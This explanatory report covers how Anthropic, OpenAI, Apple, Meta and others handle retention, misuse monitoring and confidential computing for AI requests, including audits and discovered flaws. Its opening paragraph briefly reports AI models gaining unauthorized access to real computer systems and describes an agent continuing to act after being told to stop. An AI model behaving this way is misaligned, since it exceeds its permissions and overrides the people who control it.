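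The companies also want to catch people who use a customer's stolen credentials, and agents that misbehave without any human attacker. In July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that keeps acting after its user tells it to stop.

Some of this detection doesn't need stored text. Anthropic already keeps classifier results for ZDR traffic, so it could notice 299 blocked requests from one account by counting them. Houze's example is harder to detect this way, because a classifier may find nothing wrong with either conversation, and its results would give no reason to connect them. Investigators who learn of a new attack may also want to search last week's traffic for it, which old classifier scores may not let them do. The argument for keeping content is therefore strong for slow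 attacks made up of innocent-looking steps, but weaker for repeated attempts at the same forbidden request, which is the first example Anthropic gives.

Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research, an analyst interviewed in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), points out that no system can detect behavior over time without remembering something. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI disagree about how much of the original content a provider needs in addition to such signals. He says Anthropic wants enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wants the customer to hold the case and the provider only the alert.

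It is unclear how well a 30-day record works for catching attacks. An attacker could spread the work over several months, so that the early records are deleted before the attack is finished. Neither company's announcement of its new system says how many attacks this kind of monitoring has caught, so outsiders can't weigh the benefit against the downside for honest customers whose content is logged.

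### Why customers objected

Anthropic denies that it wanted the retained data for training and says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, it wrote that the decision to require retention posed "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. The safety explanation is more believable because Anthropic accepted this risk.

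TokenKarma, in an article for corporate technology chiefs, lists practical problems with mandatory retention. Banks and healthcare companies had negotiated their data-handling rules around zero data retention (ZDR). Some service providers had promised clients by contract that no third party would retain their data. Security teams routinely paste sensitive material into models. Even customers that agreed with Anthropic's reasoning had to pay for new reviews and contract amendments.

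TokenKarma also says The Verge reported that Microsoft was limiting its employees' use of Fable 5 over the change. If this second-hand report is accurate, it would put Microsoft in an awkward position, because Microsoft sells access to the same model through Foundry.

The accounting firm from the earlier example would have had the same problem if it had promised its clients that no AI company would keep their tax letters. It would have had to either change that promise before its agent could use Fable or keep the agent on an older model.

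### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI previewed its alternative, Private Safety Processing (PSP), on 19 August 2026. PSP extends OpenAI's automated checks on ZDR traffic from single requests to patterns across related requests.

For ZDR customers, the content stays in storage that the customer controls. OpenAI's automated systems examine it, but OpenAI doesn't specify in its announcement whether they do this inside the customer's storage or after reading the content from it. If they find a risk, the customer receives the full alert and OpenAI receives only the category and severity. OpenAI can use these to decide whether to act against the account, but its staff can't open the conversation behind the alert.

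Suppose the accounting firm's agent finds a client's passwords in a folder and uses one to sign in to the tax office's website. OpenAI might receive a high-severity alert for credential theft, with no information about the client. The firm could check its own records of the session and see that the client had approved the login, but it might have to show OpenAI some of those records to clear itself. Although OpenAI leaves that choice to the customer, a firm whose agent had stopped working would be under pressure to share them.

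OpenAI's announcement doesn't specify which requests the customer must store or for how long. *OpenAI прагне перевершити Anthropic за допомогою нових засобів захисту конфіденційності клієнтів* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes a monitor that starts capturing interactions once triggered and then analyzes them across sessions. If that is right, a customer's record would contain much less than a full log of its traffic.

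By November, OpenAI had added ZDR with PSP to its documentation on data controls. Customers must set up their own storage and meet further technical requirements. The usual exceptions to ZDR still apply.

The same documentation describes two arrangements that OpenAI can impose when it withdraws ZDR from a customer for a particular model.

Under Private Retention, formerly called "Eyes Off", OpenAI keeps content in encrypted logs on infrastructure it manages. Its staff may review the content only if the law requires it. For automated safety review, OpenAI may keep flagged content and a sample of requests, including unflagged ones.

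OpenAI can use Safety Retention when it considers it reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI may then keep the content its classifiers flag, and its staff may read that content. Retention of the customer's other content doesn't change.

Encrypting the Private Retention logs under OpenAI's own keys would protect them from a thief but not from OpenAI, so a customer should find out who holds the keys before relying on the arrangement. In August, OpenAI said it was developing an option to store content on its own infrastructure under keys that the customer controls and OpenAI's staff don't have. The November documentation describes the logs only as encrypted, and refers customers to an appendix of OpenAI's technical white paper for details.

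### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on 1 September, along with Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) suggests that other AI companies could follow the same pattern, answering customers' complaints when they launch better models. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, the company worked on the design with more than 100 customers and spoke to every American bank classed as globally systemically important.

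EFS is similar to PSP. The customer can keep the monitoring data in its own storage account at Amazon, Microsoft or Google, under its encryption keys, access rules and audit logs. Anthropic's automated systems analyze a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, or the use of stolen credentials. They send any flags directly to the customer, whose staff investigate. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* quotes Munish Kumar Sharma, the security chief of Wells Fargo, one of the banks that helped with the design. In the announcement, the bank says that it keeps custody of the data and Anthropic operates the detection.

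Anthropic is less specific than OpenAI about what it learns when its software flags something. OpenAI lists the category and the severity. Anthropic says that no review by its employees is "required", but doesn't say what information about a flag it receives. An industry group quoted in the announcement mentions having discussed the conditions under which a person is allowed to look, which suggests that such conditions exist, but the announcement doesn't list them.

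Customers choose separately whether to use their own storage, their own keys and fully automated review. A firm could keep its logs in its own cloud and still leave human review by Anthropic switched on. If a company says it uses EFS, its clients would still need to ask which of the three controls it has turned on.

Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer's cloud provider bills for storing, reading and writing the data, and for moving it out of the cloud (egress). The egress fees suggest that content leaves the customer's account for analysis in at least some setups. One customer quoted by Anthropic says the logs "don't go anywhere else unless we want them to". Both could be true if customers authorize the transfer when they set up the system.

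### What changed in September, and what did not

Some news reports made the announcement sound like the end of the June rule. CX Today's headline, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, gives this impression most strongly, and TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* also leaves out who qualifies. The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models* more accurately notes that customers still have to store data that Anthropic's systems can monitor.

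On 24 November, 30-day retention was still the default for every Covered Model, and Anthropic still said it would roll out EFS in phases. Companies can request access, but Anthropic's request page, *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, says that submitting the form doesn't guarantee it.

Until EFS is ready for them, eligible customers can use Fable with ZDR. This offer excludes Mythos and covers only the customer's internal business applications. Anthropic's real-time classifiers still check all traffic, and the company can change or withdraw the offer, for example in response to misuse.

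The temporary offer is more private than the system that will replace it, because under ZDR neither side has to keep a monitoring log. It also weakens Anthropic's argument that retention is essential, since the company now runs Fable without retention for some customers. Anthropic could reply that choosing these customers and limiting them to internal use keeps out most potential attackers. But Anthropic gave the theft of business customers' credentials as one reason for retention, and a thief using an eligible bank's credentials would also be covered by the bank's ZDR.

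The table compares the arrangements as the two companies describe them. OpenAI's exception for suspected child abuse images applies in addition.

| Arrangement | Where the content is after the reply | Access by the provider's staff |
|---|---|---|
| Covered Models by default | With Anthropic or the cloud company, for at least 30 days | A small group of reviewers, for example after a flag |
| Temporary ZDR for Fable | Nowhere, apart from ZDR's exceptions | None, apart from ZDR's exceptions |
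| EFS with all three controls on | In the customer's cloud account | Not required |
| OpenAI's ZDR with PSP | In storage the customer controls | None |
| OpenAI's Private Retention | In encrypted logs on infrastructure OpenAI manages | Only if the law requires it |
| OpenAI's Safety Retention | Flagged content stays with OpenAI | Staff may read flagged content |

### How close this comes to zero retention

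Ordinary ZDR should leave no log of the tax task. A customer-held system that records whole requests would add all 244,000 tokens, about a megabyte of text, to the accounting firm's storage account. If the firm ran 1,000 similar tasks a day and kept each log for 30 days, it would have about 30 gigabytes of its clients' letters, emails and tax returns in one place.

The log may contain little that is new to the firm, which already has most of the original documents. But it collects them in an easily searchable form, and a thief or dishonest administrator would need access to only one account. A court could also order the firm to hand over the log, while an order against the provider, like the one in the New York Times case, might produce much less than before. Gogia says the burden of investigating incidents has moved to the customer, and much of the risk has moved too.

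The provider's software still reads the content. OpenAI and Anthropic would both say this differs from a person reading it, and the difference is important for most customers. An employee can remember a client's name or copy a document, but a program that returns only a category and a severity can't pass on either, so the protection depends on the program returning nothing else.

Customer-managed keys don't settle that question. OpenAI's *EKM technical FAQ* explains how the company uses such keys in other products, through envelope encryption. OpenAI's servers generate a data key and encrypt the content with it. The customer's key service then encrypts the data key with a second key, which OpenAI never sees, and OpenAI stores the encrypted data key. To read the content later, OpenAI's software sends the customer's service a request to decrypt the data key.

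This protects well against someone who steals the stored files, and it lets the customer cut off access by refusing further requests to decrypt the data key. But the software needs a working data key and the readable text in memory each time it reads the content. Whoever controls the software at that moment could change it to save the text or send it elsewhere. PSP may handle keys differently, but any system that searches text for signs of misuse must either isolate the searching program from the company that runs it or ask customers to trust that company.

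### What a customer can check

A customer with its own storage account has more evidence than it had when it relied only on a promise of deletion. It can see which prompts and answers were recorded. The account's access log can show which files the provider's software read and when. A cloud key service can usually log each request to decrypt a key. If the provider's software read ten times as much data as the customer had stored that week, the customer would at least have a reason to ask for an explanation.

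The customer could also test the arrangement by revoking the provider's access to the key. Reads of the stored content should then fail. New alerts could still appear without the provider having broken its promise, because requests still reach the model in readable form and the real-time classifiers still check them. An alert that depended on old conversations would be more suspicious, since the provider might have kept another copy or data derived from them.

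None of these checks can rule out another copy. The provider has to process each request to answer it, and the customer's log doesn't show what else the provider's servers did with it. The same limit applied to cereblab's captures of Grok Build.

The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* noted in August that the technical details were not yet public. A white paper can help experts find weaknesses in a design, but it can't prove that the provider's servers run the system it describes. Gogia also sees verification as the difficulty, because the architecture is feasible and security companies have long worked with derived signals.

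Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy infrastructure, argues in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that encryption, confidential computing and remote attestation can provide stronger and more auditable guarantees than a policy alone. Attestation could let a customer confirm which program would read its content before releasing the decryption key. Tetali also lists unsolved problems, including appeals and software updates. Updates are difficult because a provider has to change its detection software as attacks change, and each new version could behave differently from the one the customer or an auditor approved.

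### What individuals get

Individual subscribers get neither system. PSP is for eligible businesses and API customers, and OpenAI's settings for Free, Go, Plus and Pro users haven't changed. Anthropic's June rule changed nothing for its subscribers, because Anthropic already stored their conversations.

Someone who connects a personal agent to Fable with an ordinary Anthropic API key gets the 30-day default. The maker of an agent for the public can't use the temporary ZDR offer, because it covers a company's internal applications. Anthropic lets certain products extend the offer, but only to eligible business customers. An individual who wants ZDR therefore has to choose a model outside the Covered Models list, such as Claude Opus 4.8 on Bedrock.

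People who use an agent at work may have less privacy from their employer. With EFS or PSP, the employer receives the alerts and can hold the record of what an employee's agent read and wrote. If an employee asks a work agent about a medical bill, Anthropic's staff may never see the question, but the employer's security team could.

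## Apple Private Cloud Compute: checking the server before sending data

Customers who hold their own logs still have to trust the provider about what its servers do with each request. With Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC), an iPhone or Mac first checks which software a server is running and sends data only if that software is on a public list. Individuals with a recent Apple device can also use PCC, at no extra charge.

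PCC handles requests from Apple Intelligence, the AI features built into Apple's devices, when the device's own models aren't powerful enough. Apple announced it in June 2024 and released it that October, according to *The Unofficial Guide to Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Mortensen, 2025), a talk by the founder of a company that sells a similar service. Devices may use PCC even for fairly simple tasks. *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute* (Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues, 2026) found that a Mac proofread text by itself but sent text to PCC to summarize it, put it in a table or draft a reply to an email. The Mac made this choice without telling the user and had no setting to keep everything local.

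To summarize the tax letter, the server has to read it. End-to-end encryption, which stops Apple from reading iMessages, would also stop the model from reading the letter. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's first technical account of the system, describes the risks of an ordinary cloud service. A provider that promises not to log prompts could release a version that logs them by mistake, and no outsider could detect it. An engineer repairing a server during an outage could copy users' data along with everything else.

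### The five requirements

Apple designed PCC to meet five requirements.

| Requirement | Meaning | How Apple implements it |
|---|---|---|
| Stateless computation | PCC uses the data only to answer the request and keeps none of it afterward, even for debugging | Servers delete each request after the reply, and a restart makes stored data unreadable |
| Enforceable guarantees | Technical limits protect the data, not company rules | Servers run only code that Apple has signed. Load balancers and other outside equipment have no keys to the data |
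| No privileged runtime access | Apple's staff can't bypass the protections, even in an emergency | The servers have no remote login, debugging tools or general-purpose logging |
| Non-targetability | An attacker can't go after one person's data without attacking the system broadly | Requests carry anonymous tokens and pass through another company's relay |
| Verifiable transparency | Outsiders can inspect the software and confirm that Apple's servers run it | Apple publishes the software and a log of every release |

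The second and third requirements remove capabilities instead of forbidding their use. Mortensen gives the example of SSH, a common program for logging in to a server remotely. Administrators could break a company's rule against using SSH on a machine that holds private data, but they can't use SSH there if the company has removed it.

### How a device identifies the software on a server

A measurement is a cryptographic hash of the software a machine has loaded. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value of fixed length. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different value. Because nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same value, a measurement can be used to identify the software.

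When a PCC server starts, its hardware measures the code as it loads. The Secure Enclave, a separate security processor on Apple's chips, holds private keys that are designed never to leave it. The server uses these keys to produce an attestation, a signed statement containing its measurements and a public key for encrypting requests. If the attestation didn't tie the public key to the measurements, a dishonest server could show a genuine attestation and then have the device encrypt the letter for another machine.

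The device compares the measurements with a transparency log, a public list of releases that Apple can add to but can't remove from unnoticed. The log is a Merkle tree, which hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, and so on until one value, called the root, remains. Changing an old entry would change the root, so anyone who had saved an earlier root could detect it. A device can confirm that a release is in the log without downloading the whole list, because it needs only about log₂ *n* hashes for a log of *n* entries, or about ten for 1,000 releases.

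Husain and Nguyen (2026), in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox*, write the device's test as a formula:

A(B) = VerifyAttestation(m(B)) ∧ m(B) ∈ L

Here B is the server's software, m(B) is its measurement and L is the log. The device accepts the server only if the attestation is valid and the log contains the measurement.

### One request from start to finish

Suppose an iPhone user asks for a summary of the tax letter.

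1. The phone has already shown Apple that it may use PCC and received a long-lived token, which it exchanges for a batch of one-time tokens. Apple signs both kinds with blind signatures, a method of signing a token without seeing it, so it can't later recognize whose token it was. Mortensen compares them to coins for an arcade, where the machine accepts a coin without knowing who bought it.
2. The phone asks for available servers. A load balancer, which doesn't know who is asking, offers a small group of them.
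3. The phone checks each server's certificate and attestation, and looks for the measurements in the log. It rejects any server that fails.
4. The phone encrypts the letter so that only the servers it has accepted can decrypt it.
5. The phone sends the encrypted request through a relay run by another company, which Mortensen identifies as Cloudflare. The relay can see the phone's internet address but not the letter. Apple's equipment receives the request without the address.
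6. Apple's gateway checks the one-time token and passes the request to a server. The server decrypts the letter, checks the long-lived token and runs the model.
7. The server returns the summary and deletes the letter.

The relay protects the user's identity only if its operator and Apple don't share their records. The small group of servers limits the damage if an attacker takes over one machine. For example, if Apple had 10,000 servers and the phone encrypted each request for 20 of them, one compromised server could decrypt about one request in 500. The attacker couldn't choose whose requests those were. (These numbers are illustrative.)

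Apple erases data in two ways, one stronger than the other. At every restart, the Secure Enclave creates new random keys for the server's storage and doesn't keep the old ones, so nobody can read what the server wrote before. Between restarts, erasure depends on the software deleting each request as Apple intended. Dittmar and colleagues point out that no cryptographic protocol can force a server to delete data it has read. The device therefore has to verify exactly which software the server is running.

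### A build that logs requests

Suppose an Apple engineer adds one line of code that saves the text of each request, then installs the new build on a server. The measurements below are invented and shortened.

| Software on the server | Measurement | In the log? | What the phone does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published build | 7c1e… | Yes | Sends the letter |
| Build with extra logging | b904… | No | Declines |
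| Build with extra logging, showing an attestation copied from another server | 7c1e… | Yes | Encrypts the letter for the other server, so this one can't read it |
| Build with extra logging, after Apple adds it to the log | b904… | Yes | Sends the letter |

The second row is the main advantage over a contract. xAI could turn Grok Build's uploads on or off from its own servers, and OpenAI's customers can't see a change in its logging. If Apple changed the logging code in PCC, it would have to add a new measurement to the transparency log before any phone would send data to a server running the new build. The same would apply if a court ordered Apple to change that code to record requests.

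In the last row, however, the phone sends the letter to a server that keeps a copy. The phone can use the measurement to identify which build the server is running, but not to determine what that build does.

Husain and Nguyen demonstrated this on a small model of PCC that they wrote in Python. They focused on Apple Reference Image, a feature that certifies photographs as genuine and sends the raw picture to PCC for processing. They built two servers that processed photographs identically, except that one also kept information about each picture. When the log contained both servers' measurements, both servers passed every check and returned identical files for all 27 test photographs. When they removed the measurement of the server that kept information, the client rejected that server.

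The second server ran one training step on a model using a 64 × 64 pixel version of each picture and saved part of the gradient, the numbers used to adjust a model during training. These numbers didn't look like a photograph, but the picture could be calculated from them. For a neuron that computes *z* = *w* · *x* + *b*, where *x* is the picture, the gradient of the error *E* with respect to the weights *w* is (∂*E*/∂*z*)*x*, and with respect to *b* it is ∂*E*/∂*z*. Dividing the first by the second gives *x*. The researchers used this method to recover every small picture almost perfectly, each from about 48 KB of saved numbers.

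The first part of this result follows from the setup, because Husain and Nguyen put both builds in the log themselves. The second part is more informative, because an inspector who looked only for saved photographs would miss the gradient. The test doesn't show that Apple trains on anyone's pictures, and the model lacks some of PCC's protections. On a real PCC server, a restart would make the saved gradient unreadable, and only certain predefined logs and metrics can leave the machine. A build that kept data permanently would have to get around both protections, which would give inspectors more to find.

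### What researchers can inspect

Apple promises to publish the software image of every production release so that researchers can compare it with the log and study what it does. But it can wait up to 90 days after adding a release to the log. During that time, a phone can send data to a server whose software nobody outside Apple has been able to read. The log entry is still a deterrent, because Apple can't quietly withdraw a release that would later embarrass it.

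Researchers can also run PCC software on their own Macs in the Virtual Research Environment, according to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*. They can start a release in a virtual machine, send requests to a demonstration model, and modify or debug the software. In the logging example, a researcher could send a request containing a canary and search the virtual machine for it. The search would probably find the engineer's extra line, but could miss code that saved data only in unusual circumstances or in another form.

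Apple has also published the source code of some components, including the program that checks attestations on the user's device and the program that filters logs before they leave a server. Both matter to anyone worried about retention. But PCC doesn't have reproducible builds, so researchers can't compile the source and get the same measurement that Apple's servers report. They have to study the compiled programs instead, and Apple has removed the names that would make those programs easier to follow.

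Apple pays for reports of serious flaws, up to $1 million for one that lets an attacker remotely run any code with any permissions. One flaw shows why the inspection is needed. Drinor Selmanaj, founder of the security company Sentry, reports in *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) that he received $150,000 for a path traversal flaw, which lets an attacker reach files outside the intended folder. According to Belfiore's *Il reçoit 150 000 dollars pour avoir réussi à hacker Apple* (2026), Selmanaj used a faulty check during a server's startup to write files with the highest system privileges. He then redirected data connected with AI requests to his own machine.

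Amir (2026), in *Apple Pays Sentry Founder $150,000 for Private Cloud Compute Vulnerability*, describes the redirected data as telemetry, which may not include the text of prompts, but PCC is still supposed to prevent this kind of leak. The mistake was in Apple's own code, so a server with the flaw could have had a valid attestation and a measurement in the log.

Users can see on their own devices which PCC software handled their requests, but a list of measurements means little to someone who can't study the software. In practice, most users rely on researchers to inspect it and on Apple to respond to what they find.

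### What the SOC 3 report adds

The attestation depends on Apple's certificates. If Apple issued a certificate to a fake server, that server could report any measurement, and checking it against the log would not expose the fake. The accounting firm Ernst & Young examined how Apple prevents this in a SOC 3 report, a shorter form of the SOC 2 report that OpenAI and other companies give their customers. A SOC 3 report leaves out the detailed tests and results.

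EY's *2026 Apple PCC SOC 3 Report* covers May 2025 to April 2026 and concludes that Apple's controls were effective. A server must pass five checks before it receives a certificate, and people from three separate Apple teams must take part. The controls are meant to confirm that the hardware is genuine, that nobody has tampered with it since it left the factory, and that Apple's certificate equipment hasn't issued any certificates outside this procedure. Outsiders can't confirm these three things by studying software.

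The auditor examined the "provisioning system", the process of preparing servers for use. The report repeats Apple's commitments on deletion, but the procedures it describes in detail are for hardware and certificates. The auditor gives no opinion on the integrity of Apple's AI services and did not examine users' devices or physical security at the three outside companies that house some of the servers.

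The auditor's report is on Apple's website, but it is meant for Apple's management, business customers and members of a program for security researchers. Anyone else who reads it must agree not to rely on it, so an ordinary iPhone owner can read the conclusion but has no claim against the auditor if it is wrong.

### The WiSec 2026 study

Dittmar and colleagues, at the Hasso Plattner Institute and the Technical University of Darmstadt, tested whether Apple's devices do what its documentation describes. They presented the results in June 2026 at WiSec, a conference on wireless and mobile security. They reverse-engineered the PCC software on a Mac with some security features turned off, then confirmed the results on a research version of the iPhone. They watched the messages between the device's programs while it summarized a note, and changed the stored tokens to see what Apple's servers would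 accept. They also built a chatbot on top of PCC and, in all, sent more than 40,000 requests.

| Apple's claim | What the team found |
|---|---|
| Devices follow the published protocol | They do, with differences in how the tokens work |
| PCC keeps no user data | Replies didn't depend on earlier requests |
| Nobody can link a user's requests | A server that holds both tokens and an extra value, the salt, can link them |
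| A one-time token works once | The team used the same token two to five times |
| PCC checks that the one-time token came from the long-lived token | Tokens from two different Macs worked together |

The first result is the most important for users, because the check protects them only if their device performs it. The second is weaker evidence, because a server's replies might reveal that it was using earlier requests but wouldn't reveal that it had only saved copies.

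The salt is the main privacy problem. Each one-time token contains a number that the device calculates by hashing the long-lived token together with the salt. Anyone who has the one-time token, the long-lived token and the salt can repeat the calculation and link requests made with the same long-lived token. Apple gives all three only to the server that processes the request, so an attacker would have to compromise that server. The tokens still wouldn't reveal the user's name, but a request that included a tax letter would.

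Apple says it includes the long-lived token so that it can act against abuse in the future, and that it doesn't currently use the token for this. Anthropic and OpenAI consider it necessary to look for misuse across many requests. Apple relies on limits on the number of requests instead, probably because its features mostly perform fixed tasks and its models were less capable. In the team's comparison, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored well above PCC's model on MMLU, a general knowledge test.

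The other token problems are mainly Apple's concern, since they could help someone use more free computing than Apple intends. One also matters for transparency. When the team replaced the signature on a long-lived token with zeros, the server accepted it. Apple's published source code contains a check that should have rejected the token, but the check appeared to be switched off, so someone who had read only the code would have been wrong about how the running system behaved.

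Dittmar and colleagues reported all their findings to Apple before publication. They say Apple clarified its documentation but left the protocol and the checks unchanged.

### Servers at Google

Until 2026, PCC ran only on Apple's own chips. Apple had developed new models with technology from Google's Gemini, and on 8 June it announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the most demanding tasks, including those in which an agent uses tools, would run on NVIDIA processors in Google's data centers. The five requirements stayed the same, but users now depend on more companies.

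| Company | Role on Apple's servers | Role on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Makes the chips, approves the software and certifies the servers | Approves the software |
| Intel | None | Isolates PCC's virtual machines from the rest of the server |
| NVIDIA | None | Protects data while its processors run the model |
| Google | None | Operates the data centers and supplies the Titan chip, which helps verify how a server starts |

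Apple has tried to avoid depending entirely on any one of these companies. If an attacker could use a component to steal users' data, hardware from at least two independent vendors must attest to that component's software. Someone who stole one vendor's signing keys shouldn't be able to pass off a fake server as genuine. Apple also keeps an append-only, cryptographically verifiable ledger of all the Google hardware in the system. Apple and Google wrote open-source software for the host machines, and *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026) says outsiders can inspect it.

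A second vendor makes it harder to lie about which software is running, but it may not help if an attacker can read data directly from one vendor's chip. Researchers with physical access to servers have already defeated some of Intel's protections. Apple says it doesn't rely on those protections alone, and that outsiders must be able to inspect all the software on the machine, including the host's operating system. Husain and Nguyen add that more vendors mean more firmware and supply chains that could contain a flaw. The last row of the logging example still holds, because a phone would accept any build that Apple had approved and logged.

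The new servers lacked some protections at launch. Apple said it would add them gradually during a preview over the summer but didn't list them. The latest SOC 3 report covers a period that ended before the announcement, so it provides no assurance about the servers at Google. Apple has promised to publish all the software for these servers and give researchers access to live ones in a research mode.

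### Agents and data that leave PCC

This design suits a single summary better than an agent, which has to remember earlier steps and contact other services. ConductAtlas recorded changes to the contents page of Apple's PCC security guide in July 2026. A new entry describes an agent that works over a continuing connection "with bounded cross-request state", meaning that some information survives from one request to the next. In 2024, Apple had promised to keep user data only until the server returned its response. For an agent, the promise may now be to keep data only until the connection ends, much as OpenAI and Anthropic hold some conversations in memory.

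The guide also describes servers that check other servers on behalf of the user's device. When an agent's task runs on several servers, the device may therefore check only the first one and rely on that server's software to check the rest.

PCC doesn't protect data after it leaves, such as when an agent searches the web or emails the accountant. Apple's devices can also pass questions to ChatGPT. PCC doesn't process those requests, so the SOC 3 report excludes them. OpenAI's terms apply instead. Some information goes from PCC to Apple by design. For Apple Reference Image, this includes an identifier for the camera sensor and some details about the photograph, but not the raw picture.

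People who use OpenClaw or Claude Code can't simply switch to PCC. Dittmar and colleagues found no interface that lets other companies' software send requests to PCC, and they had to disable some of the Mac's main security features to make their chatbot work.

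## Confidential computing on Intel, AMD and NVIDIA hardware: services, audits and attacks

Apple doesn't let other companies' agents send requests to Private Cloud Compute. But anyone can buy or rent Intel and AMD server processors and NVIDIA graphics processors (GPUs) that offer similar protection. Meta and several startups have built private AI services on this hardware, and some of the startups' services work with personal agents. Researchers can also buy the hardware to attack it, and in 2025 they showed that someone with physical access to a server could defeat its protections with equipment costing less than $1,000.

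### How a confidential virtual machine works with a GPU

Cloud companies usually divide each server into virtual machines. A program called the hypervisor manages them and can normally read their memory. In a confidential virtual machine (CVM), the processor encrypts the memory with a key that it never gives the hypervisor, and blocks attempts to move or alter the data. AMD's version of this technology is called SEV-SNP, and Intel's is called TDX.

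Large language models also need GPUs. The white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025, updated October 2026) explains how Meta's servers connect an AMD CVM to an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

1. As the CVM starts, a security processor on the AMD chip measures its startup software, including the kernel, the core of the operating system. This software checks the rest of the system before loading it.
2. The CVM asks the GPU for a signed report on its firmware and settings, and compares the report with values from NVIDIA. If they don't match, the CVM shuts down.
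3. The CVM and the GPU set up an encrypted channel for the prompt and the results.
4. When a user's phone connects, it sends a random number. The AMD chip signs an attestation that covers this number, the CVM's measurements and a public key. The phone checks the attestation before it sends any messages.

The AMD attestation identifies the software in the CVM and the chip's security version. The NVIDIA attestation shows that the GPU is genuine and runs approved firmware in confidential mode, but it doesn't identify the language model or the program that handles the prompt.

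The phone checks a confidential virtual machine (CVM) that coordinates the request. That CVM checks a second CVM, which runs the model and checks the GPU. Because the phone doesn't check the GPU itself, an attacker who can fake the processor's attestation can run the model on a GPU with no protection.

Meta also notes that the GPU doesn't encrypt its own memory, and that GPUs of the H100's generation don't encrypt the data they send one another when several run a model together. Meta considers both gaps hard to exploit because the connections are very fast and nobody sells equipment for intercepting the traffic between GPUs. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell GPUs can encrypt that traffic.

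### Private Processing, Private AI Compute and independent services

WhatsApp encrypts messages end to end, so Meta's servers can't normally read them. Private Processing lets users ask for a summary of unread messages or help with writing without giving up that protection. The WhatsApp app on the user's phone checks the attestation and looks for proof that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, has logged the software. Unlike Apple's log, Cloudflare's isn't a Merkle tree, so outsiders depend more on Cloudflare to keep the log's history intact.

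The service is designed to keep nothing between requests. The phone resends the conversation each time, and Meta has turned off the persistent prompt cache. Log lines can leave the CVM only if they match approved patterns, which are part of the attested software.

Meta promises to give eligible researchers the compiled programs, sometimes after a delay, typically of up to 90 days. It keeps the models and system prompts private but logs a hash of each. Users can turn on a feature that records what their phone sends to Private Processing, the replies and the attestations. An ordinary user could check whether the phone sent only the intended messages, but checking the attestations takes expertise.

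Web searches are an exception to the protection. If the model needs current information, it writes a search query and sends it unencrypted to Meta, which passes it to a search company. The model can send five queries per prompt, each up to 100 characters long, so a prompt can leak at most 500 characters. That is enough for a name, an address and a tax number. Meta doesn't attach the user's identity to the queries, and users can read them afterward or turn off web search.

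Google launched Private AI Compute in November 2025. According to Google's *Private AI Compute*, the service runs Gemini models on Google's own AI chips, called TPUs, and uses remote attestation to connect the user's device. Google also uses AMD's SEV-SNP for part of the system. In a technical brief, Google describes the protections of its TPU platform as "comparable to a typical TEE". TechInformed reported that the first features to use the service were Magic Cue, which offers suggestions on Pixel 10 phones, and the Recorder app.

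NCC Group (2025), a security company, spent 100 person-days examining Private AI Compute. Its review excluded the AMD platform and the phone apps, so it doesn't confirm that the apps check the attestation correctly. NCC Group found that the timing of traffic through the relay that hides users' IP addresses could identify users under certain conditions. According to The Hacker News (2025), Google considered the risk low because traffic from many users makes the pattern hard to see. In its brief, Google promises more ways for outsiders to verify the service in later releases.

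Personal agents have better options among independent services that run open-weight models, which anyone can download. Tinfoil, a startup, runs such models on NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. It publishes its server code and supplies client software that checks the attestation before sending a prompt. Its interface follows OpenAI's format, so many agents can connect to it. But if a user gives the agent Tinfoil's web address without using the client software, nothing on the user's machine checks the attestation.

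Developers can also build their own service with OpenPCC, an open-source framework from Confident Security, Mortensen's company. InfoQ (2025) recommends it to people interested in private inference.

| Service | Does the user's device check the attestation? | Is the code public? | Can an outside agent use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private Processing | Yes, in WhatsApp | Partly. Researchers can get compiled programs, and some components are open source | No |
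| Private AI Compute | Yes, according to Google | The library that sets up the connection is open source | No, it serves Google's own features |
| Tinfoil | Yes, with Tinfoil's client software | Yes | Yes |

### Trail of Bits' review of Private Processing

Meta hired the security company Trail of Bits to examine Private Processing before launch. Six consultants worked on it in February 2025, with full access to the source code and servers. The resulting report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025), found no sign that Meta could read users' data during processing or kept it afterward. It also found 28 problems, eight of them rated "high" in severity.

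One problem could have let Meta identify the person behind a request. Like Apple, Meta hides users' internet addresses behind a relay run by another company, Fastly. The phone encrypts its request with a public key belonging to Meta's gateway.

Hess and colleagues found that the phone fetched this key from Meta over a connection that identified the user. Meta could therefore have given each user a different key and recognized users by which key decrypted a request, even though the relay hid their addresses. A dishonest employee could then have sent one person's requests to a server the employee had already compromised.

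The flaw didn't expose messages by itself, because they had another layer of encryption that only the CVM could remove. The auditors rated the flaw "medium". It would still have defeated the purpose of the relay, and the technical standard Meta was following requires companies to guard against this kind of tracking.

Meta fixed the flaw by having Fastly distribute the keys. WhatsApp checks Meta's signature on them, so Fastly can't substitute its own. The fix works only if Fastly gives every user the same key and doesn't cooperate with Meta to identify people, but the relay already depended on that.

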